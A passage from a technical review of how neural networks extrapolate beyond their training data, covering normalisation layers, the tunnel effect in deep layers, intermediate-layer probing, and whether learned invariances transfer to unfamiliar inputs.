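Runaway growth and drift to a constant can occur in the same network, because they result from different changes to the input. Within a region, a ReLU network outputs Vx + a, where a collects the effects of the biases. Once the input is far enough out to stay in one region, multiplying it by α gives αVx + a, and the biases matter less and less. Blur or noise leaves the input at a similar size but can move it into directions to which the weights respond weakly. Then Vx shrinks and a matters more. (The change may also switch units on or off, which alters V and a, so this is only the general tendency.)

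The CIFAR-10 network tested by Hein and colleagues shows both effects. Its average confidence was 94.9% on familiar photographs, 82.5% on smoothed noise of ordinary scale, and 99.9% on unsmoothed noise scaled by a median factor of 8.1. The two kinds of noise differed in smoothing as well as scale, but the contrast fits the explanation.

The number of inputs also matters. A network that computes x² has only one input, so leaving the training range always means making x larger or smaller. An image has thousands of pixels, and a corruption can change most of them while barely changing the network's weighted sums. Kang and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs.

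Rocha and colleagues also attribute the drift to the softmax, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, and to layers that bound the representations. But bounded outputs alone do not explain it. Scaling pushes softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1, away from the class shares. The sigmoid network fitted to x² was also bounded, but it levelled off near 20 and 23, while the best constant guess for training points spread evenly between −3 and 3 would have been about 3.

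Removing the high frequencies from speech is closer to corrupting the input than to scaling it. In the 2013 experiment, this changed the wideband network's output by 2.03 nats, which measures only how far the probabilities moved. They may have moved towards the overall shares of the speech sounds, or the network may have become confident in the wrong sounds. These cases would call for different remedies, since low confidence would give a warning only in the first.

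### What normalisation layers change

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's totals separately for each input. It subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

zⱼ becomes (zⱼ − μ)/σ

The totals (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Multiplying an input by a large factor therefore has almost no effect beyond this layer. The later layers receive a vector of fixed length, so for given weights their output is bounded.

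That limit could still be enormous. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied how training affects it, using the same infinitely wide networks as Xu and colleagues. They prove that without layer normalisation, some training sets make the output, averaged over random starting weights, grow without limit. With one normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network, the average output stays bounded for every training set and every input. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, since other weights that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily large outputs.

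Their argument leads to the bound

|average output| ≤ n C Y / λ

where n is the number of training examples, Y the largest target value in magnitude, C a constant set by the architecture, and λ a number that is small when some training examples are nearly indistinguishable to the network. The published formula instead takes the square root of C Y / λ. That cannot hold in general, because multiplying all targets by 100 also multiplies the average output by 100 but would raise the published bound only tenfold. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion that a bound exists, but with a small λ the bound may be too large to be useful.

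In experiments with small networks, adding a single normalisation layer improved predictions outside the training data. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the same network without it. On proteins in the training range, R² was 0.59 to 0.60 with normalisation and 0.58 without. The network without normalisation made more extreme predictions on the large proteins. Normalisation also improved age estimates for faces from ethnic groups absent from the training data.

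A bounded output can also be wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on a straight line, the ordinary network continued the line, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Layer normalisation therefore helps when extreme predictions are the main danger, but harms when the trend continues beyond the training data. In a classifier, it limits how large the class scores (logits) can grow, but a gap of 10 between the top two is enough to make the classifier nearly certain.

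Batch normalisation, the usual choice in convolutional networks, does not prevent a ReLU network's output from growing without limit far from the training data. After training, it applies averages and standard deviations stored during training, which makes it a fixed linear step. The network therefore still consists of linear pieces.

Neither layer normalisation nor batch normalisation prevents the drift caused by corrupting the inputs. Kang and colleagues trained networks with each method and with neither, and found similar trends in all of them. As the inputs became less familiar, the representations overlapped less with the weights, and the biases accounted for more of the output.

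## Do the deeper layers help or harm on unfamiliar data?

Kang and colleagues found that a trained layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions. A deep network applies many such layers in a row, so the parts of an input outside those directions fade. This helps if those parts are noise, but hurts if they matter for an unfamiliar input or a new task. Researchers examine the layers one at a time to find where information is gained or lost.

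### Linear probes and numerical rank

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's representations while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe classifies new inputs well, flat boundaries can separate the classes at that layer. A low score is harder to interpret, because the layer may still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

Numerical rank measures how many directions a layer's representations vary in. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) compute the variance of the representations along each of a set of perpendicular directions and count the directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest. A layer with 512 units has a rank of 10 if only ten directions exceed that threshold.

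A drop in rank does not prove that information is gone. Suppose one unit encodes an object's shape, another encodes its colour, and both vary equally. If the next layer shrinks the colour signal to a hundredth, its variance falls to a ten-thousandth of the shape signal's, and the rank drops from 2 to 1. A probe could still read the colour by giving it a very large weight.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues trained image classifiers on small photographs and fitted a probe to every layer. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers and then levelled off, often long before the output. In the remaining layers, the rank of the representations fell, reaching about the number of classes in most networks. The researchers call the first part of the network the extractor and the rest the tunnel. By their main criterion, the tunnel begins where a probe first reaches 95% of the network's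 final accuracy.

| Network | Training data | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The split is clear in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 it depends heavily on the criterion. If ResNet-34's final accuracy were 90%, the layers between the two thresholds would raise probe accuracy from 85.5% to 88.2%, a small but real contribution.

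Inside the tunnel of VGG-19, the representations of images in the same class move closer together, while the centres of the classes move apart. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all training images of a class have nearly the same representation. With ten classes, there are then only ten distinct points, which can vary in at most nine directions around their average. This explains why the rank settles near the number of classes.

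The tunnel adds little to probe accuracy, but the trained network still relies on it. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, performance dropped significantly. Extra layers also seem to go into the tunnel, since adding them to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

The test on unfamiliar data used networks trained on CIFAR-10, with probes fitted to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined along with the rank. The deeper representations made the new classes harder for a probe to distinguish. Every probe was trained on labelled examples of those classes, so the decline can't be explained by an old classifier being applied to unfamiliar images.

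### Networks without a tunnel

These experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect also occurs under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes. For each network, they used eight other image collections, such as flowers, birds and aircraft, and computed

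retained accuracy = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

If the best layer gives 50% and the last hidden layer 40%, the network retains 80%. Harun and colleagues classify retention below 80% as a strong tunnel effect, and 39 networks fell below that level on average across the eight collections. Another 13 had a medium effect, 8 had a weak one, and 4 had a negligible one, retaining at least 95%. The proportions depend on which networks the researchers chose to train, but the four exceptions show that the effect isn't universal.

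Comparisons between matched experiments show what strengthens or weakens it:

| Comparison | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without and with randomly cropped and mirrored training images | 64.26% and 78.41% |
| VGG-type network with 17 and with 11 layers | 69.41% and 89.19% |
| VGG-type network with and without pooling in its first two stages | 64.85% and 84.40% |

Adding more images per class changed the effect little, but spreading a fixed total of 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened it. A likely reason is that a network has to preserve more differences to tell 100 kinds of object apart than to tell 10 apart.

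Retained accuracy can make a network look better than it is, because it compares the last hidden layer only with the best layer of the same network. A network with poor representations throughout would retain 100%. Harun and colleagues therefore also multiplied each network's accuracy above chance on its own classes by its accuracy above chance on the new ones. On this measure, the 11-layer network scored 0.28 and the 17-layer network 0.25, a much smaller difference than the 20 points in the table. By contrast, increasing image resolution from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels had a small effect on retained accuracy but a large one on the combined measure.

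Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak. Their revised hypothesis is that the tunnel starts later when the training data are more diverse, and disappears when they are diverse enough. The eight networks also differ in design and training method, so the controlled comparisons are better evidence for this hypothesis.

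The two studies' results also differ on whether the late layers are useful after a network has been trained on another task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They then retrained a linear classifier on the first five, which reached 74.4% accuracy when attached directly to the extractor but only 56.1% when attached after the tunnel. Harun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, but found that keeping the late layers raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.4% on small images and from 52.5% to 57.2% on large ones.

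### Neural collapse and its costs

Compression can still be useful for the classes a network trained on. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which image networks with lower-dimensional late representations generalised better. Compression does harm when someone uses those representations for other classes.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared error rates on familiar and unfamiliar data in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The network consists of an encoder followed by a projector, and the projector's representations were closer to collapse. On the training classes, the error rate was 32.0% with the projector's representations and 33.9% with the encoder's. On eight other image collections, the average error rate was 63.5% with the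 projector's representations and 52.6% with the encoder's. The extra compression thus lowered the error rate by about two points on the training classes but raised it by about eleven on the other collections.

Across the layers of a ResNet-18, stronger collapse also went with fewer errors in telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones taken from other collections. One plausible reason is that an image stands out when it falls between the tight clusters of familiar classes.

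The best layer for detecting unfamiliar data may depend on how the data has changed. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that altered versions of familiar images are easier to detect from intermediate layers than from the network's final outputs. This makes sense if the later layers suppress evidence of the alteration. However, the paper chose the best layer after seeing the results, and that layer differed between types of change.

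### New classes and corrupted images

The tunnel experiments test whether enough information survives to recognise new classes. A test with the original classes under new conditions, such as the 2013 test on narrowband speech, measures whether the existing classifier still works. The two can have opposite results. A network that only has to separate cats from trucks may discard fur colour. A probe for telling ginger cats from black ones would then fail, but the network might recognise cats better under coloured light. Conversely, a layer may preserve everything needed to recognise a blurred cat, yet the existing classifier may fail because blurring has moved the representation across a class boundary.

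Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze several trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to their layers using only clean images. They then tested the classifiers on the original classes in CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Classifiers on the best intermediate layer were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than those on the last hidden layer. On four altered versions of ImageNet, including silhouettes and drawings, the advantage was 0.3 to 2 points.

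The procedure somewhat favours the intermediate layers, because Uselis and Oh chose the best of several layers using a separate set of corrupted images. A user with only clean images would not know which layer to pick. Uselis and Oh also trained the classifiers on corrupted images to test what information the layers retain. In that test, the intermediate layers' advantage on CIFAR-10-C was 6.3 points for a ResNet and 1.3 for a vision transformer.

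The gains were largest under a different kind of mismatch, in which the proportions of certain groups change, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Accuracy on the worst-handled group was 56.0% for a classifier on the last hidden layer and 82.0% for one on the best intermediate layer. Uselis and Oh think that intermediate layers are less sensitive to the change. To support this, they compared two averages within each group: the squared distance between training and test images, and the squared distance between training images. The two differed more in the last hidden layer, especially for small groups.

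Neural collapse could produce part of this result. Suppose the average squared distance is 10 between training images and 12 between training and test images, a ratio of 1.2. If a later layer pulls the training images together, the distances might become 1 and 3, a ratio of 3. The measure would then show greater sensitivity even though the test images moved closer to the training images.

Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, retrained the deeper layers instead of bypassing them. They kept the first part of a trained ResNet-20 and trained the rest from new starting weights on CIFAR-10.

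| Network | Error on clean images | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 31.6% |
| Only the first block kept | 8.8% | 32.6% |
| First two blocks kept | 8.5% | 32.9% |

The original deep layers handled corrupted images slightly better than their replacements. With one block kept, most of the increase in error also appears on clean images, so it is weak evidence of a problem specific to corruption. With two blocks kept, the error rose by 0.5 points on clean images and 1.3 on corrupted ones. Ruan and colleagues report single figures without a measure of random variation, and differences this small could partly be due to chance.

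All three networks have the same depth, so the experiment doesn't test whether removing layers would help. It suggests that how the deep layers develop during training affects their robustness. This is compatible with Uselis and Oh's findings, because the original deep layers could perform better than retrained ones and still perform worse than a classifier attached to an earlier layer.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 larger vision transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five types of corruption. As the corruption became more severe, the best place to attach the classifier moved earlier in the network, and its advantage over the usual place at the end grew.

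The advantage tended to be smaller for models that had trained on more data. With speckle noise, choosing the best place raised the accuracy of a conventionally trained vision transformer by 3.5 points, from 74.5%. It raised the accuracy of DINOv3, a model of the same size that learned from far more images without labels, by only 0.5 points, from 88.4%. With motion blur, the gains were 2.7 points for the conventionally trained model and zero for DINOv3. The two models also differ in other ways, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

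These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best place using the test results. They also compared several positions inside each layer, so the gains do not come from depth alone. Like Lin and colleagues, they left out the class token, which may put the last layers at a disadvantage in models that compute their answer from it.

### Intermediate layers in language models

Most large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers also use the models' representations for other tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment or grouping articles by topic. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several language models on 32 such tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the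 best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layers become too specialised in the training task.

They also measured how compressed the representations were, using the entropy

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. Entropy is zero if all variation lies along one direction and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is spread equally over four. Unlike numerical rank, it takes into account how unevenly the variation is spread.

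In models that predict the next token, the entropy within a text was lowest in the middle layers. In the tunnel, by contrast, compression is strongest near the output. Since the language models' middle layers are both compressed and useful for many tasks, compression is evidently not harmful in itself, and its effect depends on which differences it preserves.

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) found a similar pattern in Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels. Images of the same class were most likely to be neighbours in the middle of the network, where the representations had the fewest dimensions. As with text, the training task seems to determine which layers are most useful.

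Odonnat and colleagues obtained smaller gains with nine newer language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. On 24 classification tasks, the best depth was between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. Using a layer's ordinary output at 60% depth changed the average accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.3 points compared with the last layer. Using normalised values from inside the same layer raised it by 2.0 to 3.5 points, so much of the gain came from where in the layer the values were taken.

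The two studies may differ partly because they used different tasks. Skean and colleagues included clustering and ranking, which usually compare representations directly, without a trained classifier that could compensate for how awkwardly they are arranged. Both studies mainly show that intermediate layers contain information useful for new purposes. Neither tests whether a language model would predict unfamiliar text better without its last layers.

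### What later layers cannot restore

Once a layer gives two inputs x and x′ exactly the same representation, no later layer can tell them apart. If h is the network up to that layer and g is everything above it, then

h(x) = h(x′) implies g(h(x)) = g(h(x′))

In practice, differences usually shrink without vanishing, so a later layer might enlarge them again, but only if doing so helped reduce the loss during training.

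The same invariance can both help and harm. English rarely uses pitch to distinguish words, so a recogniser trained on English might learn to ignore it. That would help with speakers whose voices are unusually high or low, but it would also make the deeper layers a poor basis for recognising Mandarin, where pitch does distinguish words. The English training data contains no information about whether pitch will matter later.

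Some of the loss can occur well before the final layers. In a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, Doimo found that the first layers removed patterns irrelevant to the classes. By layer 34, the representations formed a single cloud. Animals and objects separated at around layer 97, and the individual classes only at around layer 140. Doimo also cites a theoretical result that a classifier that concentrates a data set in a small region of its representation space has a small error on new data of that kind, but its error on other data can be arbitrarily large.

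Further training can change which layers work best. Odonnat and colleagues probed a vision model before and after training it further on new image collections. When the new images differed substantially from the original training data, accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers before the further training, but rose all the way to the final layers afterwards.

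## Does an invariance learned on some inputs hold on others?

Linear probes show what information a layer retains about unfamiliar data, but not whether the layer is invariant to the same changes in that data as in familiar data. A network trained on digits in every orientation may have learned to ignore rotation in general, or it may have learned separately what an upright 4, a sideways 4 and an upside-down 4 look like. Either network would do well on rotated digits, but only the first would also ignore the rotation of a letter or a shirt.

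### High accuracy without invariance

Moskalev and colleagues compared learned and built-in invariance on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They trained five-layer fully connected networks on 10,000 images. One network learned only from randomly rotated images, which is called data augmentation. Another also shared its first-layer weights across the four orientations, which made it invariant by design. In a second experiment, they shifted the digits to one of three horizontal positions instead of rotating them.

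The researchers measured invariance in three ways. The KL error is the KL divergence between the class probabilities for an image x and those for its transformed copy gx. The logit error compares the class totals before the softmax:

logit error = average of ½ ‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²

Saliency similarity compares the saliency maps for x and gx, which score how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Moskalev and colleagues turned the map for gx back to the orientation of x and computed its cosine similarity to the map for x. The similarity is 1 if the two maps show the same pattern.

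| Transformation | Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | shared weights | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Horizontal shifts | shared weights | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Horizontal shifts | augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Horizontal shifts | augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

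The augmented network was almost as accurate as the one with shared weights, but it was far from invariant. A logit error of 98.6 means that turning a digit typically moved the logits by a distance of about 14. Changes of this size can leave the softmax probabilities almost the same. For example, if the logits for "3" and "8" are 30 and 5 for an upright digit, and 20 and 2 for the same digit on its side, the network is practically certain of "3" both times, yet the logit error is ½(10² + 3²), or 54.5.

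The low saliency similarity suggests that the network uses different features for different orientations. This evidence is weaker because the procedure discards every pixel that scores below 90% of the maximum. The few remaining pixels can differ considerably even if the full saliency maps are similar.

To test the networks on shifted data, Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The augmented network's KL error rose rapidly even after a slight shift. The network with shared weights kept its KL error low and lost less accuracy.

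### Forcing invariance with a penalty

The third network in the table had the logit error added to its loss:

total loss = classification loss + ν × logit error

A larger ν enforces invariance more strictly, and Moskalev and colleagues adjusted it to reach a target saliency similarity of 0.95. The penalty also kept the KL error low on shifted data, but it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for quarter turns and 3.1 for shifts. With quarter turns, the network's outputs remained invariant under the shift, but it retained less of its accuracy than the network with shared weights.

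They attribute the loss of accuracy to a side effect: the penalty makes a network less sensitive to every change in its input, including changes that matter. Their proof covers a linear network Wx, a single image and training on the penalty alone. If ε = x − gx is the difference between the image and its transformed copy, the weights after training time t are

W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt)

The exponential shrinks the network's response in the direction ε towards zero and doesn't change its response in perpendicular directions. The proof therefore shows that the penalty doesn't increase the network's maximum sensitivity, but not that it reduces sensitivity to unrelated changes.

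A linear network that learns invariance to rotation from many images must also become invariant to some other changes. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, use images of digits with 14 × 14 pixels, or 196 numbers. A quarter turn moves the pixels around in groups of four, so the output of a linear network that is invariant to quarter turns can depend only on the 49 group sums. The output stays the same when brightness moves from one pixel of a group to another, whether or not a rotation caused it.

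A nonlinear network can avoid this loss of accuracy. The network with shared weights was perfectly invariant and the most accurate, so the loss must come from how the penalty produces invariance. Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest factor by which each network enlarges a small input change. This factor was considerably smaller with the penalty than with augmentation alone, for both turns and shifts. They found the same with two other versions of the penalty, including one that divides the logit error by the squared size of the logits, so that shrinking all the logits doesn't reduce the penalty.

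Other training methods, such as SimCLR, reward invariance while discouraging general insensitivity. SimCLR trains an image network to represent altered copies of an image similarly and different images differently. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) compared it with three other networks of related design on ImageNet photographs. Mirroring a photograph changed SimCLR's representation the least, relative to the typical distance between representations of different images. But SimCLR had been trained on mirrored photographs, so this result does not test whether the invariance transfers to unfamiliar data.

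### From common classes to rare ones

A less demanding form of transfer is between classes of the same data set. For example, rotation invariance might transfer from a character that a network has seen in thousands of orientations to one it has seen in only five. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a data set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5, and repeated this for 30 random orders of the classes. They rotated each remaining image once by a random angle. In two other versions of the data, they varied the background brightness or the stroke thickness.

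The networks were less invariant for smaller classes with all three transformations, as measured by the KL divergence between class probabilities. Smaller classes have both fewer characters and fewer transformations, so Zhou and colleagues also built training sets with the same number of original images in every class and varied only the number of transformed copies. The networks were still less invariant for classes with fewer transformed copies, so the variety of transformations accounts for most of the difference in invariance.

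Showing the rare classes more often in the later part of training helped, but did not remove the gap. Repetition shows the network the same five rotated images more often without adding new rotations. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a second network, without class labels, to imitate the transformations in the data, and used it to make new versions of the rare characters. This made the classifier more invariant and more accurate on small classes. They applied the method only to background brightness and stroke thickness, because they knew of no image generator of this type that had learned rotation.

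The test made transfer hard, because the largest class supplied 61% of the 7,864 training images and only about six classes had more than 100. A network that saw rotation in hundreds of well-represented classes might transfer the invariance better. Speech networks do show some transfer between types of noise. In experiments by Serdyuk and colleagues, training with airport noise alone apparently helped with other types.

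### From digits to other images

Kvinge and colleagues found more transfer than Moskalev and colleagues did. They trained ten convolutional networks on MNIST digits turned by multiples of 45 degrees, and ten networks with invariance to these turns built in. All reached more than 98% accuracy. They then measured how far turning an image moves its representation h in the last layer before the classifier:

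invariance error = (average distance from h(gx) to the mean over all turned copies of x) / M

Here M is the average distance between the representations of different images in the test set. An error of 0.1 means that turning an image moves its representation a tenth as far as replacing it with another image would.

On unfamiliar images, the augmented networks had much lower error than untrained networks of the same design. Building in the invariance lowered the error further, but only slightly compared with the gap between trained and untrained networks. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance carries over mildly to unfamiliar data such as corrupted images. They are more cautious about images from entirely different domains, where a network may appear invariant because it barely responds to its input.

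On the second measure, which compared class probabilities, the untrained networks were the most invariant, ahead of those with built-in invariance. An untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities for every image, so rotating an image hardly changes them.

Duan and Montúfar trained two-layer networks on 1,000 or 5,000 digits in all four orientations, then measured

invariance error = average over g of (1 − f(gx) / f̄(x))²

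where f̄(x) is the average output over the four orientations. They tested on other digits and on random noise, in which each pixel is an independent draw from a bell curve. The median error did not rise significantly on the noise, and they describe the learned invariance as fairly robust.

*Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) also reports successful transfer. The researchers used an autoencoder that describes each image by an angle and a separate ten-number code. They trained it on the digits 0 to 4, then used the similarity of the codes to tell rotated copies of a digit from images of other digits. This method worked well on the digits 5 to 9. It also worked on clothing after training on digits, and on faces of people absent from the training data. An ordinary autoencoder did worse.

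The test by Gupta and colleagues is lenient, because the code only has to place a picture closer to its own rotated copy than to a picture from a different class. The design also provides a separate place for the angle, so the network only had to learn to recognise the angle and didn't have to discover that pictures can vary by rotation.

### Why the results disagree

The studies that tested augmented networks on other data differ in almost every respect:

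| Study | Network | Measure | Unfamiliar images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskalev and colleagues | five layers, fully connected | KL divergence between class probabilities | digits blended with clothing | error rises rapidly |
| Kvinge and colleagues | convolutional | distance between representations, relative to other test images | corrupted digits, other image collections | invariance mildly carries over |
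| Duan and Montúfar | two layers | deviation of the output, relative to its average | random noise | error barely rises |

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. In the augmented network of Moskalev and colleagues, the four copies of a digit can have representations that are far apart but nearly the same class probabilities, as long as they stay on the same side of the class boundaries. Nothing in the training keeps the four copies of an image that is half digit and half shirt on the same side. If one copy receives a probability of 99% for a class and another receives 1%, with the rest going to one other class, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats. The KL error can therefore rise steeply even if the distances between representations stay the same. On this reading, the network already lacked invariance on ordinary digits, as the logit error showed, and the shifted data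 make this visible in the KL error too.

The comparison also depends on normalisation. Suppose turning a digit moves its representation by 2 while different digits are 10 apart, and turning an unfamiliar image moves it by 1 while different unfamiliar images are 4 apart. The absolute movement is half as large for the unfamiliar images, but the relative error is higher, at 0.25 rather than 0.20. Kvinge and colleagues computed M from the unfamiliar images, so their measure would correctly show a loss of invariance, whereas the KL divergence is not normalised in this way.

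Duan and Montúfar divide the error by the network's average output, which doesn't detect insensitivity to the input. A network that gives the same output for every noise image would have an error of 0. Kang and colleagues found that outputs often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, so the low error on noise may reflect this drift as much as learned invariance. Comparing the error with the distance between outputs for different noise images would help distinguish the two.

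The size of the shift alone cannot explain the results. Random noise images were the test images least like digits, yet they barely increased the error. Moderately unfamiliar images may be harder because the network still responds strongly to them. But none of these studies applied another study's measure to its own networks, and the networks differ in design, so this explanation is untested.

### When augmentation gives exact invariance

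In some idealised networks, augmentation gives the same result as built-in invariance. Duan and Montúfar prove this for deep linear networks trained with squared error on all transformed copies of each example, provided that the transformations preserve lengths, as quarter turns do. The best solution is exactly invariant. Because the network is linear, if it gives an image x and its transformed copy gx the same output for enough images to span the input space, it does so for every image, including those outside the training set.

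They extend the result to infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, in the same kernel regime that Xu and colleagues used for extrapolation. The prediction there is a weighted sum of similarities K between the test input x and the training examples xᵢ in all their orientations:

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ Σ_g K(x, gxᵢ)

Rotating both inputs by the same angle leaves their similarity unchanged. Rotating only the test input therefore has the same effect as rotating every training example by that angle in the opposite direction. Since the sum includes every training example in all orientations, this only reorders its terms. The argument holds for any test input x, including an image of a shirt or random noise.

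Ordinary networks depart from this ideal because K has the required symmetry only on average over random starting weights. A network with 128 units per layer starts with particular weights that respond differently to different orientations, and training removes those differences only as far as the training images require. In Duan and Montúfar's experiments, the two-layer networks became more invariant with more training data but less invariant with more hidden units, so at this size they show no sign of approaching the infinitely wide case.

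### What built-in invariance covers

A designer can get the same guarantee in a network of any width by averaging each hidden unit over the transformations. For a two-layer ReLU network and quarter turns, this gives

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ¼ Σ_g relu(wⱼ · gx)

Each unit applies the same weights wⱼ to all four orientations of the input and averages the results. Anselmi and colleagues prove that this method gives exact invariance. Turning the input only changes the order of the four results, so their average stays the same for any weights, even before training.

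The proof requires the transformations to form a group, meaning that combining any two gives another in the set and that each can be undone by one in the set. Rotations by 0, 10 and 20 degrees do not form a group. Turning the input by 10 degrees would produce copies at 10, 20 and 30 degrees instead, and their average could be different. A designer who wants invariance only to small tilts, for example so that the network can still distinguish a 6 from a 9, cannot get an exact guarantee this way.

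The guarantee also weakens when a transformation doesn't fit the pixel grid. Turning an image by 45 degrees, for example, requires estimating new pixel values from neighbouring ones, which introduces small errors. Kvinge and colleagues found that the equivariance of their specially designed networks declined from block to block, and they suspect that these errors accumulate.

Sharing weights adds no parameters, but the network has to evaluate each unit once per transformation, so eight rotations, each with and without mirroring, require 16 evaluations per unit. Augmentation makes training longer. In the linear experiments by Duan and Montúfar, it needed four times as many training examples and about four times as many parameters as building the invariance in. The saving in parameters is specific to linear networks, which can average the four orientations of the image before the first layer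 and so reduce 196 inputs to 49.

Many kinds of variability are not described by any known group of transformations. Kvinge and colleagues give the example of a change of background, which no fixed rule can describe for all photographs. Removing the high frequencies from speech, as in the 2013 experiment, follows a simple rule but cannot be undone, so it does not belong to a group either. A designer could still make a recogniser exactly invariant to this removal by never using the top seven filters, but would have to know in advance that those filters might fail.

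Building one invariance into a network does not give it others. Rocha and colleagues trained networks to predict r⁻², where r is a point's distance from the origin. One group received r, which made the networks exactly invariant to rotation, and another received the point's ordinary coordinates. The invariant networks were about as accurate at unfamiliar angles as at familiar ones, with errors of 0.046 and 0.049. At unfamiliar distances, their error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of the networks that received coordinates.

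### The exactness criterion

In a 2026 preprint, Rocha and colleagues use this result to argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. Structural equivalence means that the parts of the representation and the operations on them correspond to those of the process for every permitted input. For example, a program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, but a ReLU network fitted to x² is not, however small its error between −3 and 3.

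They call this property exactness at inference. A program that computes exact probabilities from given ones has it, so the property doesn't require whole numbers or logical rules. During training, a system may search for a rule by any method, including trial and error or an approximate neural network, as long as it applies the rule exactly when it makes a prediction. Rocha and colleagues cite a system by Evans and Grefenstette that uses gradient descent to find a logic program and then runs the program. After training on the integers from 0 to 6, it worked on integers of any size.

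Nearly every modern system contains a fitted network, so the criterion needs a rule for combinations of exact and fitted parts. Rocha and colleagues propose that a computed quantity has the limits of only those fitted parts on the path from the input to that quantity. In the r⁻² experiment, the network discards the angle before the fitted part begins, so the fitted part cannot cause errors when the angle changes. The model fails on distance, which the fitted part does process.

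Hamiltonian neural networks, which predict the motion of physical systems, are a less obvious case. The network learns an energy function H of position q and momentum p, and the designer supplies the equations of motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The learned energy H then changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is 0 for any H. The system therefore conserves the learned energy exactly, even if the fitted function gives the wrong path. Far from the training data, the learned energy may differ from the true energy.

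The rule also implies that errors can build up when a system chains fitted parts together. If part k has an error of εₖ and each later part j enlarges differences by at most a factor Lⱼ, the final error is at most

Σₖ εₖ Πⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ Lⱼ

If each of 20 chained parts adds an error of at most 0.0001 and multiplies differences in its input by at most 2, the limit on the final error is about 105. If the factor is ½ instead, the limit stays below 0.0002. Exact parts add no error in either case, so only chains of fitted parts that enlarge differences are at risk.

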